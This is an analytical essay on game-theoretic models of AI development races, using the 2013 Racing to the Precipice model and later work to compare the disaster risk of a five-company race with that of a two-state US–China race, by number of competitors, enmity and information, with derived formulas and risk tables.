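# Number of competitors, enmity and information in AI race models, applied to firms and states

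## What the race models describe, and the two settings compared

AI race models are mathematical models of developers who compete to build a powerful artificial intelligence and can work faster by giving up safety. Most belong to game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Researchers use these models to work out how much safety developers give up and which conditions make them give up more.

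Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, counts two "barely controlled" AI races, one among about five companies and one between the United States and China. Do several mildly hostile companies that know much about one another cut safety more than two hostile states that know little? In most of the models, danger rises with the number of competitors and with their hostility. The company race therefore looks worse because it has more competitors, while the state race looks worse because its competitors are more hostile. The models disagree about the effect of information.

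### A prize, a cost and a shared disaster

The models share three assumptions: being first brings a prize, being safe slows a competitor down, and a disaster hurts everyone, including the competitor that causes it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts these assumptions into a simple model. Each team has a capability, meaning its ability to build the technology before counting any gain from cutting safety. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster. The losers' precautions don't reduce this risk, because only the winner turns on its AI.

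In a historical example from *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), the physicist Edward Teller feared that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the US government to delay so that the team could do more calculations. His colleagues showed that ignition was improbable, but some worry lasted until after the first test. The government continued partly because it did not know how far Germany had got with its own bomb.

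The disaster differs between models. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, have in mind dangers such as a crisis that escalates by accident or a weapon that spreads out of control. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), the disaster is an event that permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms in their model care only about that loss, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they also cared about the harm to society.

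### Equilibrium in a small example

An equilibrium is a set of choices where no competitor can gain by changing only its own choice. It need not be good for anyone.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) contains a game that shows this with little arithmetic. Two countries each choose between a moratorium, with a safety level of 1, and racing, with a safety level of 0.85. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival wins safely, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. Suppose further that a disaster is worth 0 to both, that the countries are equally capable, and that a country which races always beats one which does not. Each country can then expect the following:

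| Winner's advantage | Neither races | It races alone | Its rival races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.425 |
| W = 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.765 |

When W is 1, racing has a higher payoff whatever the rival does (0.85 against 0.5 if the rival doesn't race, and 0.425 against 0 if it does). This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. In the only equilibrium both race, with a 15 percent chance of disaster, although each would do better if neither raced.

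When W is 0.2, a joint moratorium is an equilibrium, because a country that broke it would get 0.85 instead of 0.9. Joint racing is also an equilibrium, because stopping alone would lower a country's payoff from 0.765 to 0.68. Which one occurs depends on what each country expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find the same pattern among firms. When the risk is high relative to the profit from developing further, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops.

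Restraint looks more stable than it is when countries have only two options. With W at 0.2, a country that could trim its safety level from 1 to 0.99 and still win outright would get 0.99 instead of 0.9. Its rival would then benefit from cutting its own level to 0.98. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach an equilibrium through small successive cuts. In their model, the cuts stop when the added risk to a team from another cut would outweigh its better chance of winning.

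### Competitors, enmity and the weight of capability

Three parameters carry the comparison between companies and states: the number of competitors, their enmity, and their information.

The number of competitors, n, is the number of developers in the race. Enmity, e, measures how bad a competitor considers a rival's safe success. At e = 0 a competitor does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values above 1, at which a competitor would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

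Enmity, which Emery-Xu and colleagues write as η, measures the stakes of the race rather than hatred between competitors. They also describe it as the opportunity cost of losing. The winner's advantage W in the example above has the same function in the arithmetic. A company that bears its rivals no ill will could still have high enmity in this sense if coming second would ruin it.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models hostility between states differently. It defines a state's security as its own capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" times its opponent's capability. The formula leaves out disaster, so a state that slows down for safety always scores worse, and both sides cut safety to the minimum. The formula captures a fear of falling behind, but it cannot show how much danger a state would accept, because danger does not lower the state's score.

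The weight of capability, μ, is the upper end of the range of capabilities. When μ is high, skill and resources mostly decide the race, and a competitor gains little by cutting safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes μ as the average difficulty of building the technology relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. Since μ depends largely on the technology, companies and states that pursue the same kind of AI should face roughly the same value.

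### Four things a competitor can know

In this literature, "information" can mean a competitor's knowledge of its own capability, of a rival's capability, of whether the rival has stopped, or of whether the rival is the sort that would stop.

In the models' "no information" case, competitors do not know even their own capability. Under "private information" each knows only its own, and under "public information" everyone knows everyone's. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that "no information" described AI research fairly well, because organisations knew what money and talent they had but not how hard AI was or which route led there. Albert Einstein's regret over the atomic bomb, quoted by Emery-Xu and colleagues, concerned a rival's capability. He said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail.

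Whether a rival has stopped is a question about conduct, and it arises only if the race takes time. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that when a firm stops, its rival learns of this after a random delay. Transparency is greater when the delay tends to be shorter. Trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being one that would stop if stopping were in its interest, rather than one that never stops. A firm could have perfect monitoring but little trust, in which case it would see at once that its rival was still racing but have little reason to think that its own restraint would change this.

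The two findings on information can both be true because they concern different kinds of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. *Racing to Ruin* warns that when news of a stop travels too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. The 2013 model doesn't address this problem, since its teams choose their level of safety once and cannot react to one another.

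Findings differ even on information about capabilities alone. In a model where luck plays a part in who wins, Emery-Xu and colleagues found public information less risky than private information, unless a small lead nearly guarantees a win.

In practice, intelligence about a rival rarely divides neatly into these kinds. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm's newest model stays hidden inside the company for a fixed time before release. Until then, the rival can't observe how capable the firm has become or whether it has slowed down. Fudenberg and Koh show that this delay makes mutual restraint harder to sustain.

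### The companies and the states as simplified cases

In this comparison, the company setting has about five competitors with low enmity and good information about each other, because they sell their products openly and hire from the same pool of staff. The state setting has two competitors with high enmity and poor intelligence about each other. Both settings are simplifications. Ferguson himself says that only two companies might matter, or as many as a dozen.

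The same models can describe both firms and states, and the two settings differ mostly in the parameter values used. The 2013 paper refers to "teams", and Emery-Xu and colleagues generalised its model for states. Fudenberg and Koh write about firms but add that their results may apply to the United States and China.

Treating the two settings separately has a drawback, because the companies operate inside the states. Ferguson expects a détente between the superpowers to calm the rivalry among American firms too. The three parameters are also not independent. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race in which each side places enormous value on being first would probably promote secrecy and make it much harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research. Most of the models take information as given, but enmity between states may be part of the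 reason their information is poor.

Here, "eroding safety" means raising the disaster risk, which is the probability that the race ends in a disaster that harms every competitor. In the 2013 model, a lower safety level for the winner is equivalent to a higher disaster risk. Some models need a different measure. The firms in *Racing to Ruin* choose only when to stop, not a safety level, and every further step adds danger, so I measure how far they push the frontier, the most advanced technology either of them has. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* compares the frontier with a safety threshold that rises steadily. Like the company leaders it cites, it uses "pacing" to mean slowing or pausing so that capability does not outrun safety.

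Evolutionary models, in which strategies with higher payoffs spread through a population, track how many developers skip precautions. In the baseline version of *To regulate or not* (2019), safe developers give up some payoff and move at normal speed, while unsafe ones give up none and move faster. Race models measure risk in different units. They can be compared on whether risk rises or falls as enmity rises, but a 15 percent chance of disaster in one model cannot be converted into years of extra development in another.

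### Whether the race has a finish line

In *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI competition is not a race at all. They say it has no end point, unlike the space race, which had one in planting a flag on the Moon. In their view, a state could turn a military lead into a lasting victory only by conquering its rival, destroying its capacity for AI research or threatening it into permanent submission, and they doubt that politicians mean any of these when they talk about winning.

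Arbel and Tokson add that knowledge leaks to competitors. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept its methods quiet. Competitors could still see from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Firms also train their models on the outputs of other firms' models. Anthropic has documented campaigns by three Chinese companies to do this, with more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades, but those leads depend on factories and craft knowledge that are hard to copy. They also concede that an AI able to improve itself might create a lasting lead, but they doubt it because returns usually diminish and hardware and electricity would become the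 bottleneck.

This objection is serious for models with a single prize, including the 2013 model, but less serious for models with continuing profits. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, nobody ever wins. Each firm earns money continuously, more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does, and Fudenberg and Koh still find that the firms cannot sustain a permanent slowdown when the risk is low enough. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) combines the two ideas. Its teams race towards a final goal and divide a market benefit in every round in proportion to their speed.

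Beliefs about the prize also matter, because a competitor cuts safety for the prize it expects, whether or not that prize exists. In its AI Action Plan, the White House describes a race that America must win, as it won the space race. Arbel and Tokson themselves worry that talk of a race can cause one.

Leaks make a lead worth less, which should weaken the urge to cut corners, but they also keep the competitors close together. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states which discover they are close in capability drastically reduce safety to win. Leaks could therefore make the race more dangerous, as long as the competitors believe there is something to win.

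## The 2013 model of a one-shot race

Armstrong and colleagues published their model as a technical report in October 2013 and in the journal *AI and Society* in 2016. Later work still builds on it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), for example, cites it for the point that the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

In this model, each of the n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. The team with the highest score (capability minus safety) wins, and its AI works with probability s, its safety level. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The winner's expected payoff is therefore s, and each loser's is (1 − e)s.

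The disaster need not be the end of humanity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* points out that an accident followed by a complete ban on the technology would also leave every firm with nothing. In *ai arms race*, a discussion of the model on the forum LessWrong, one participant objected that nothing in it is specific to AI, since a race to engineer new organisms or build a superweapon could have the same payoffs. Another agreed but thought AI fitted the model more naturally, because coming second in a nuclear arms race is "not so bad". The first participant wondered whether people would feel the same way if Hitler had put more effort into a nuclear programme. In the model's terms, they disagreed about how high e was in the race for the bomb.

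### What a small cut in safety is worth

Suppose a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε. Its score rises by ε, which might turn a narrow loss into a win. If the rival it overtakes has about the same safety level, winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, which is es. But the team might have won without the cut, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for no benefit. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

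(chance that the cut changes the winner) × es = (chance of winning anyway) × ε

Both chances depend on what the team knows. This equation gives the safety level when teams have no information or private information, but the case of public information needs a different argument.

### No information

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all the teams are in the same position. In the symmetric equilibrium, where every team follows the same rule, they all choose the same s. The most capable team then wins, so each team has a 1/n chance of winning.

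A team that cuts safety by ε changes the winner only if it would otherwise have lost by less than ε. The chance of this is about ε/μ, because capabilities are spread over a range of length μ. This chance doesn't depend on the number of teams, n. With more rivals, a team is more likely to be just behind one of them, but that rival is less likely to be in first place, and the two effects cancel.

The equation becomes (ε/μ) × es = ε/n, which gives s = μ/(en). If μ is at least en, teams choose full safety and there is no risk. Otherwise, the disaster risk is 1 − μ/(en). Adding teams reduces safety here because a team that will probably lose has little reason to take precautions that it will probably never need.

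With three teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of two thirds, and the risk is 33 percent.

### Private information

A team that knows its own capability, x, can set its safety level by a rule, s(x), instead of choosing a single number. In what is now a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each team's rule is the best one on average over the capabilities its rivals might have. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a more capable team always has a higher score because otherwise, they argue, a team would do better to destroy some of its own capability. The most capable team therefore wins in this case too.

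A team with capability x wins if all n − 1 rivals have less, and the chance of this is (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹.

More capable teams choose more safety, so scores rise more slowly than capabilities. Each extra unit of capability adds only 1 − s′(x) to the score, where s′(x) is the rate at which safety rises with capability. Cutting safety by ε therefore lets a team overtake rivals that are up to ε/(1 − s′(x)) more capable. The chance that the cut changes the winner is ε(n − 1)xⁿ⁻²/((1 − s′(x))μⁿ⁻¹).

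With both chances in the equation, most of the terms cancel and leave:

e(n − 1)s(x) = x(1 − s′(x))

A rule of the form s(x) = kx solves this. Its rate of increase is k, so e(n − 1)k = 1 − k, and k = 1/(en − e + 1). The equilibrium rule is therefore s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the biggest risks because they would rarely win without cutting safety. A strong team probably wins anyway and has more to lose from a disaster it causes.

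The disaster risk is an average over the possible winners. The highest of n capabilities averages nμ/(n + 1). When μ is below en − e + 1, the winner's average safety level is therefore nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), and the risk is 1 minus that. When μ is higher, any winner with a capability above en − e + 1 is completely safe, and the risk is (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ).

In the example with three teams, en − e + 1 is 2, so each team's safety level is half its capability. The winner's capability averages 0.75, so its safety level averages 0.375 and the risk is about 63 percent.

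### Public information

When everyone knows every capability, the race depends on Δ, the gap in capability between the top team and the second team. If the top team chooses a safety level of s, the second team can win only by choosing a level just below s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff from winning. If it concedes, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. The second team therefore gains nothing by undercutting as long as s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

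The top team therefore chooses Δ/e, the highest safety level at which the second team has no reason to undercut it. If Δ is at least e, the top team can choose full safety without being undercut. The other teams are further behind and would have to cut safety even more to win, so they don't affect the result.

Emery-Xu and colleagues get the same formula for two competitors when they reduce the luck in their model to zero. The loser's safety level is then 1 − e times the winner's. If the gap is no larger than e, this makes their scores equal, and the winner would lose the race if it took any more care. At e = 1 the loser takes no precautions, which does no harm in the model.

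The average gap between the top two teams is μ/(n + 1), so when μ is below e, the risk is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)). When μ is above e, some gaps are larger than the top team needs for full safety. Safety can't go above 1, so the surplus doesn't reduce the risk further, and the formula needs an extra term. The risk in the example with three teams is 53 percent.

| Information | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Disaster risk, low μ | Disaster risk, high μ |
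|---|---|---|---|
| None | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en), for μ < en | 0 |
| Private | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), for μ < en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
| Public | Δ/e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)), for μ < e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) |

### How the risk changes with capability, enmity and information

For three teams, the formulas give these disaster risks:

| μ | e | No information | Private information | Public information |
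|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |
| 2 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0% | 3% | 17% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 11% | 32% |

Risk falls as μ rises, whatever the teams know. When μ is close to 0, the teams take no precautions in the only equilibrium. Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little about μ but could steer research towards approaches where taking risks brings little advantage.

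Risk rises with enmity (e) because a more hostile team gives up more safety to avoid losing. Armstrong and colleagues consider enmity easier to change. They suggest building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries, merging into joint projects and agreeing on common aims.

No information is the safest case for every value of n, e and μ at which there is any risk, and the difference can be large. At μ = 2 and e = 0.5, three teams with no information are completely safe, but the risk is 32 percent if they all know one another's capabilities. A team with no information has to choose a single safety level to cover every situation it might be in. In most of those situations, cutting safety would not change the winner, so the team takes full precautions. With public information, the same teams would know when the race was close and cut safety then. With private information, weak teams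 would know they were weak and cut safety to improve their chances.

In all three cases the most capable team wins, as it would if every team took full precautions, so the cuts in safety add danger without changing the winner. With public information and a gap Δ below e, the top team gets Δ/e instead of 1, and every other team gets (1 − e)Δ/e instead of 1 − e. Every team, including those that know they will lose, would therefore gain from an agreement to be fully safe. Without enforcement, however, the second team would break the agreement, because if everyone else chose full safety, it could win with a safety level just below 1 − Δ. Winning this way is worth more to it than the 1 − e it would get by keeping the agreement.

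### When public information is safer than private information

Armstrong and colleagues found that public information can be safer than private information when μ and e are both low. Their formulas imply that it is safer for any number of teams whenever e is below 1 and μ is no higher than e. At e = 1, public and private information are equally dangerous up to μ = 1, and public information is more dangerous above that. With three teams and e = 0.5, public information becomes more dangerous than private information at a μ of about 1.7.

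At high μ, private information is much safer than public information. A team with private information takes risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. The chance of this shrinks in proportion to 1/μⁿ. With public information, the top team takes risks whenever the second team is close behind, and the chance of that shrinks only in proportion to 1/μ. In the table, doubling μ from 2 to 4 at e = 0.5 cuts the risk to an eighth with private information but only to about half with public information.

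As enmity (e) approaches 0, teams with no information or public information move to full safety, but with private information a team's safety level never rises above its own capability. Three teams with μ = 1 therefore have a risk of at least 25 percent, however small e becomes. At exactly 0, they could all choose full safety because none of them would mind losing. The risk persists at low enmity because winning is worth less, but the scores are also bunched so tightly that a team can overtake many rivals with a tiny cut in safety, and these two effects offset each other.

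Nearly friendly teams seem unlikely to run such a risk. The result also seems to depend on the model's other assumptions, because Emery-Xu and colleagues find full safety as enmity approaches 0 in a version that includes luck and in which the loser's precautions also matter. For competitors with low enmity, the 2013 model's figures for private information are therefore its least trustworthy.

Armstrong and colleagues cautiously suggest encouraging teams to share what they know about capabilities when μ and e are both low, and to keep it secret when either is higher. They add that secrecy can hinder the trust teams need to reach agreements.

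### When more teams make the race safer

With no information or public information, adding a team always increases the danger, unless the teams were already fully safe. With private information, adding a team can reduce the danger when μ is high, because weak teams are the ones that take risks, and the best team is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

At e = 0.5, adding a third team to a two-team race raises the risk if μ is below about 2.7 and lowers it if μ is higher. At μ = 2 the risk rises from 19 to 25 percent, and at μ = 4 it falls from about 5 to 3 percent. So extra teams reduce the risk mainly when the race is already fairly safe.

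Armstrong and colleagues also write that more teams will "certainly worsen the situation" when μ is low. By their formula, this is true only if e is above 1/(n² + n + 1), which is 1/7 for a step from two teams to three. Below that threshold, a third team slightly lowers the risk even at low μ, because the most capable of three teams is stronger on average than the most capable of two, and teams with low enmity have little reason to respond to the extra competition. This correction matters only when enmity is very low, and it comes from the part of the model that behaves oddly there.

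"Racing to the Precipice" recommends encouraging teams to merge. According to the paper, splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations and would require some way to stop the new teams from remembering one another's capabilities.

### The assumptions behind the results

The most important assumption is that the team with the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a strong assumption because it implies that competitors understand the research process perfectly. It also makes tiny cuts in safety valuable, since even the smallest lead wins the race. When luck has enough influence on who wins, public information becomes safer than private information even at high enmity.

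The model assumes that only the winner creates risk. Armstrong and colleagues defend this by definition, because a careless team that caused a disaster with its AI before anyone else had one would be the winner. This defence works if the only danger comes at the end of the race. It is less convincing if tests along the way are dangerous too, because the losers also run tests, and in this model they are often the most careless. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the outcome, the risk rose because each competitor got less of the benefit of its own care and so took less care.

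In the model, every team has the same enmity towards every other. With public information and two teams, only the second team's enmity enters the formula, because the top team sets its safety level according to how tempted the second team is to undercut it. A top team with no enmity towards its rival would still cut safety if the rival were hostile and close behind.

Enmity is also at most 1, so no team prefers a disaster to a rival's success. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* makes the opposite criticism of the scale, arguing that a model should allow the loss from a disaster to exceed the gain from winning, because otherwise a disaster counts as no worse than living under a rival's supremacy.

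This criticism is only partly right, because the 2013 scale can already represent a terrible disaster as low enmity. Suppose a safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win 1 − W, and a disaster −C. Rescaling these payoffs so that a disaster is worth 0 and a safe win 1 does not change anyone's choices, and it gives an enmity of e = W/(1 + C). When the winner takes everything (W = 1), a disaster as bad as winning is good (C = 1) gives an enmity of 0.5, and a disaster nine times as bad gives 0.1. Two bitter rivals can therefore have low enmity in the model's sense if both fear a disaster enough. The 2026 paper mainly adds the restriction to two options, pausing or racing, and uncertainty about whether the technology can be built.

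The model assumes that teams' capabilities are independent, which leaves out competitors who hire from the same pool of staff or copy each other's methods. If copying makes their capabilities more alike, the gaps between them will be smaller than in the model, and with public information smaller gaps mean less safety.

Finally, each team chooses its safety level once. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a more refined model could follow the race over time, include fuzzy information about capabilities, and let enmity vary between teams. Fudenberg and Koh later let firms choose their speed at every moment. In *ai arms race*, one participant argued that the single choice undermines the finding that teams are more dangerous when they know their own capability. The participant reasoned that a laboratory might spend far more on safety if its leaders believed that their current or upcoming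 work could threaten human survival, and that they could come to believe this only by learning how capable they were.

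## Five companies and two states in the 2013 model

Armstrong and colleagues give formulas for the disaster risk with any number of teams (n), any enmity (e) from 0 to 1 and each of the three kinds of information. They do not compare companies with states, so the figures in this section are new calculations from their formulas. The companies have n = 5, e = 0.2 and public information, and the states have n = 2, e = 1 and private information.

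*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* explains enmity as a percentage, so at e = 0.2 a company considers a rival's safe success 20 percent as bad as a disaster. The values 0.2 and 1 are round numbers that stand for "mildly hostile" and "very hostile", and we would need evidence to tell whether real companies and states come near them.

| μ | Five companies | Two states |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 83% |
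| 1 | 39% | 67% |
| 2 | 22% | 33% |
| 4 | 12% | 8% |

The states are more dangerous when μ is below about 2.9, and the companies are more dangerous above that. At μ = 1 the states' risk is 28 percentage points higher, while at μ = 4 the companies' risk is less than 4 points higher.

The model takes μ as given, so choosing a row requires a judgement about the technology. If μ is 1, a team with the highest possible capability that takes full precautions scores 0, the same as a team with no capability that takes no precautions, so carelessness can make up for any lack of skill. If μ is 4, the best possible team scores 3 with full precautions, and a careless rival needs a capability above 3 to beat it. In the model, the companies are the more dangerous group only in the second case, where skill and resources count for much more than corner-cutting.

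The order changes because the risk falls faster with private information than with public information as μ rises. Once μ is above 2, the states' risk is 4/(3μ²). Each doubling of μ then cuts the states' risk to a quarter and roughly halves the companies' risk.

At μ = 1, risk is spread differently across company races than across state races, which the averages don't show. About a third of company races carry no risk, because the most capable company leads by at least 0.2 and can choose full safety. The other two thirds carry an average risk of 57 percent. A race between two states always carries risk, because each state's safety level is half its capability. Even a winner with the maximum capability has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster.

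At μ = 4, about three quarters of the races are fully safe in both settings. The companies' average risk is higher only because their remaining races are riskier, averaging 52 percent against 33 percent for the states. Since the companies know one another's capabilities, they would also know whether their race was fully safe. If the two most capable companies were only 0.05 apart, the winner's safety level would be 0.25 and the risk 75 percent, whatever the value of μ.

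### What "poor intelligence" means for the states

The states' figures are based on reading "poor intelligence" as private information, where each state knows only its own capability. The phrase could also mean that states don't know even that, which is the model's no-information case. The table includes this case too, along with public information, for states whose spies find out everything.

| μ | Five companies | States, no information | States, private information | States, public information |
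|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 39% | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 22% | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 12% | 0% | 8% | 23% |

If the states have no information, they become safer than the companies at a μ of about 1.4 instead of 2.9, and they are completely safe from μ = 2. If they have public information, they are more dangerous than the companies at every μ. At μ = 2, the same two hostile states therefore have a risk of 0 percent with no information, 33 percent with private information or 42 percent with public information, depending only on what "poor intelligence" means.

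Emery-Xu and colleagues favour private information as the realistic case for states. They treat no information as a lower bound, since a state is likely to have some understanding of how to build a new technology. States also have strong reasons to hide their progress. The Soviet Union ran its biological weapons programme in "closed cities", which most maps left out and even Soviet citizens could not enter. But rivals do sometimes have public information about each other, and sometimes they want it. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953, which showed each side what the other could do.

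The paper's argument against the no-information case is reasonable for most weapons but weaker for advanced AI, because a state can count its chips and engineers and still not know how close it is to the goal. Such a state would fall between the no-information and private-information columns, which are 33 points apart at μ = 2.

None of the columns covers a state that is confident but wrong about its rival's capability. In the model, even a state with private information knows the range of its rival's possible capabilities and that every value in that range is equally likely. Real intelligence failures are often false estimates. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention that a state which overestimates its rival may put too much into capability, and that the risk is then higher than if both states knew the truth. If two hostile states tend to overestimate each other, the column for private information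 understates the risk.

When companies and states have the same kind of information, the states are never safer than the companies. With private information, the risk at μ = 1 is 54 percent for the companies and 67 percent for the states, and at μ = 2 it is 10 percent and 33 percent. With no information, the companies face no risk once μ reaches 1, while the states still face some until μ reaches 2. The companies face more risk than the states at high μ only because the states know less about each other. At e = 1, knowing less lowers the risk whenever μ is above 1.

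Emery-Xu and colleagues' article appears to contain a misprint in its condition for the μ above which public information is riskier than private information when luck plays no part. The condition has a cube where the 2013 formulas lead to a square. For e = 1, it puts the threshold at μ = 3, but at μ = 2 two states already have a risk of 42 percent with public information and 33 percent with private information.

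### Changing one parameter at a time

The companies and the states differ in three parameters. Changing these from the companies' values to the states' values one at a time shows how much each difference contributes.

| Race | μ = 0.5 | μ = 1 | μ = 2 | μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies, e = 0.2, public information | 60% | 39% | 22% | 12% |
| Two competitors instead of five | 35% | 19% | 10% | 5% |
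| Enmity of 1 as well | 83% | 67% | 42% | 23% |
| Private information as well | 83% | 67% | 33% | 8% |

Reducing the number of competitors from five to two lowers the risk, halving it at μ = 1. Greater enmity then more than triples it. Switching to private information has no effect up to μ = 1 and lowers the risk above that. At μ = 4, the risk is lower for the states than for the companies only because of this last change.

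Enmity has the largest effect partly because it differs so much between the two settings. With public information and μ no higher than e, the risk depends on e and n only through the product e(n + 1). Going from five competitors to two halves this product, and raising enmity from 0.2 to 1 multiplies it by five. When μ is much larger than e, the risk is roughly en/(2μ), so having fewer competitors divides it by 2.5 and the higher enmity still multiplies it by five. If the companies' enmity were 0.5 instead of 0.2, the two changes would nearly cancel.

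The size of each effect also depends on the order of the changes. If enmity changes first, the risk at μ = 1 rises from 39 to 83 percent. Reducing the number of competitors to two then lowers it to 67 percent, and making information private leaves it unchanged. Depending on the order, the change in enmity raises the risk by 22 to 48 percentage points at μ = 1 and by 21 to 57 points at μ = 2.

The other two parameters have less regular effects. If information changes first, the risk rises from 39 to 54 percent at μ = 1 but falls from 22 to 10 percent at μ = 2. Going from five competitors to two lowers the risk at μ = 1 regardless of the order of the changes, but at μ = 2 it raises the risk from 10 to 12 percent if the competitors have private information and an enmity of 0.2. Some of this irregularity comes from combining private information with low enmity, where the 2013 model's results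 are hard to believe.

Like the 2013 model, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which follows two states over many periods, finds that enmity raises the risk whenever it has any effect. In its model, the direction of most other effects depends on the circumstances.

The model may give too little weight to the number of competitors. With public information, more teams increase the danger only by narrowing the gap between the best two, and all teams agree on how dangerous a given safety level is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that even developers who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. The least cautious of them may then determine the outcome, a problem known as the "unilateralist's curse". The most optimistic of five companies will usually misjudge the danger by more than the more optimistic of two states. This would add a risk for the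 companies that the formulas leave out, though developers who can see one another's work may also correct one another's mistakes.

### How hostile the companies would have to be

An enmity of 0.2 for companies is a guess, so it helps to know how far it could rise before five companies became as dangerous as two fully hostile states. For low μ the answer is simple. When μ is no higher than the companies' enmity, the winning company's safety level averages μ/(e(n + 1)). The winning state's averages μ/3, with either private or public information. The two risks are equal when

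e(n + 1) = 3

Five companies would match the states at an enmity of 0.5, and three companies at 0.75. Two companies would need an enmity of 1, and would then differ from the states only in information. If the companies' enmity is 0.2, it would take 14 of them to match the states, and they would do so only if μ is 0.2 or less.

At higher μ the rule no longer holds, and the break-even enmity is lower. The table gives the break-even enmity for three, five and twelve companies with public information, each compared with two states with private information and an enmity of 1. Twelve is the top of Ferguson's range for the number of companies that might matter.

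| μ | Three companies | Five companies | Twelve companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

At μ = 1, five companies would have to consider a rival's success about half as bad as a disaster to be as dangerous as the two states. At μ = 4, an enmity of 0.14 is enough, so the companies, at 0.2, are more dangerous than the states. Adding companies also raises the danger. At an enmity of 0.2, twelve companies would be nearly as dangerous as the states at μ = 1 and more dangerous at μ = 2.

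The break-even condition also depends on what the states know. Two states with no information have an average safety level of μ/2, so the condition at low μ becomes e(n + 1) = 2. Five companies would then match the states' average safety level at an enmity of 1/3.

An enmity of 1 for the states is also questionable, since it is the highest value the model allows. If both governments feared a disaster enough to lower their enmity to 0.5, their risk with private information would be 56 percent at μ = 1 and 19 percent at μ = 2. The companies would then be more dangerous than the states once μ exceeds about 1.7. Halving the states' enmity moves this crossing point nearly as much as removing all their knowledge of their own capability.

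All these comparisons give companies and states the same μ because they are building the same technology. But μ in the formulas is also the spread of capabilities, which could differ between the two settings. Companies that hire from the same pool of staff may have similar capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues base a state's capability on factors such as GDP and military spending, which can differ widely between countries. If the companies' capabilities ranged from 0 to 1 and the states' from 0 to 2, the companies' risk would be 39 percent and the states' 33 percent. The two risks would be equal if the states' range were about 1.8 times as wide as the companies'. Shared talent could therefore make the companies the more dangerous group even when each has little enmity toward its rivals.

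### Enmity above 1

A state with an enmity above 1 would prefer a disaster to its rival's safe success. Armstrong and colleagues leave out such values. *Safety Not Guaranteed* requires enmity to be below 1 because the leaders of two rival states might both prefer a world dominated by the other to a nuclear war that annihilates both countries. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow enmity to equal 1 but not exceed it.

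The case is still worth working out because some leaders might think defeat worse than a shared catastrophe, especially one short of annihilation. The effect depends on what the states know.

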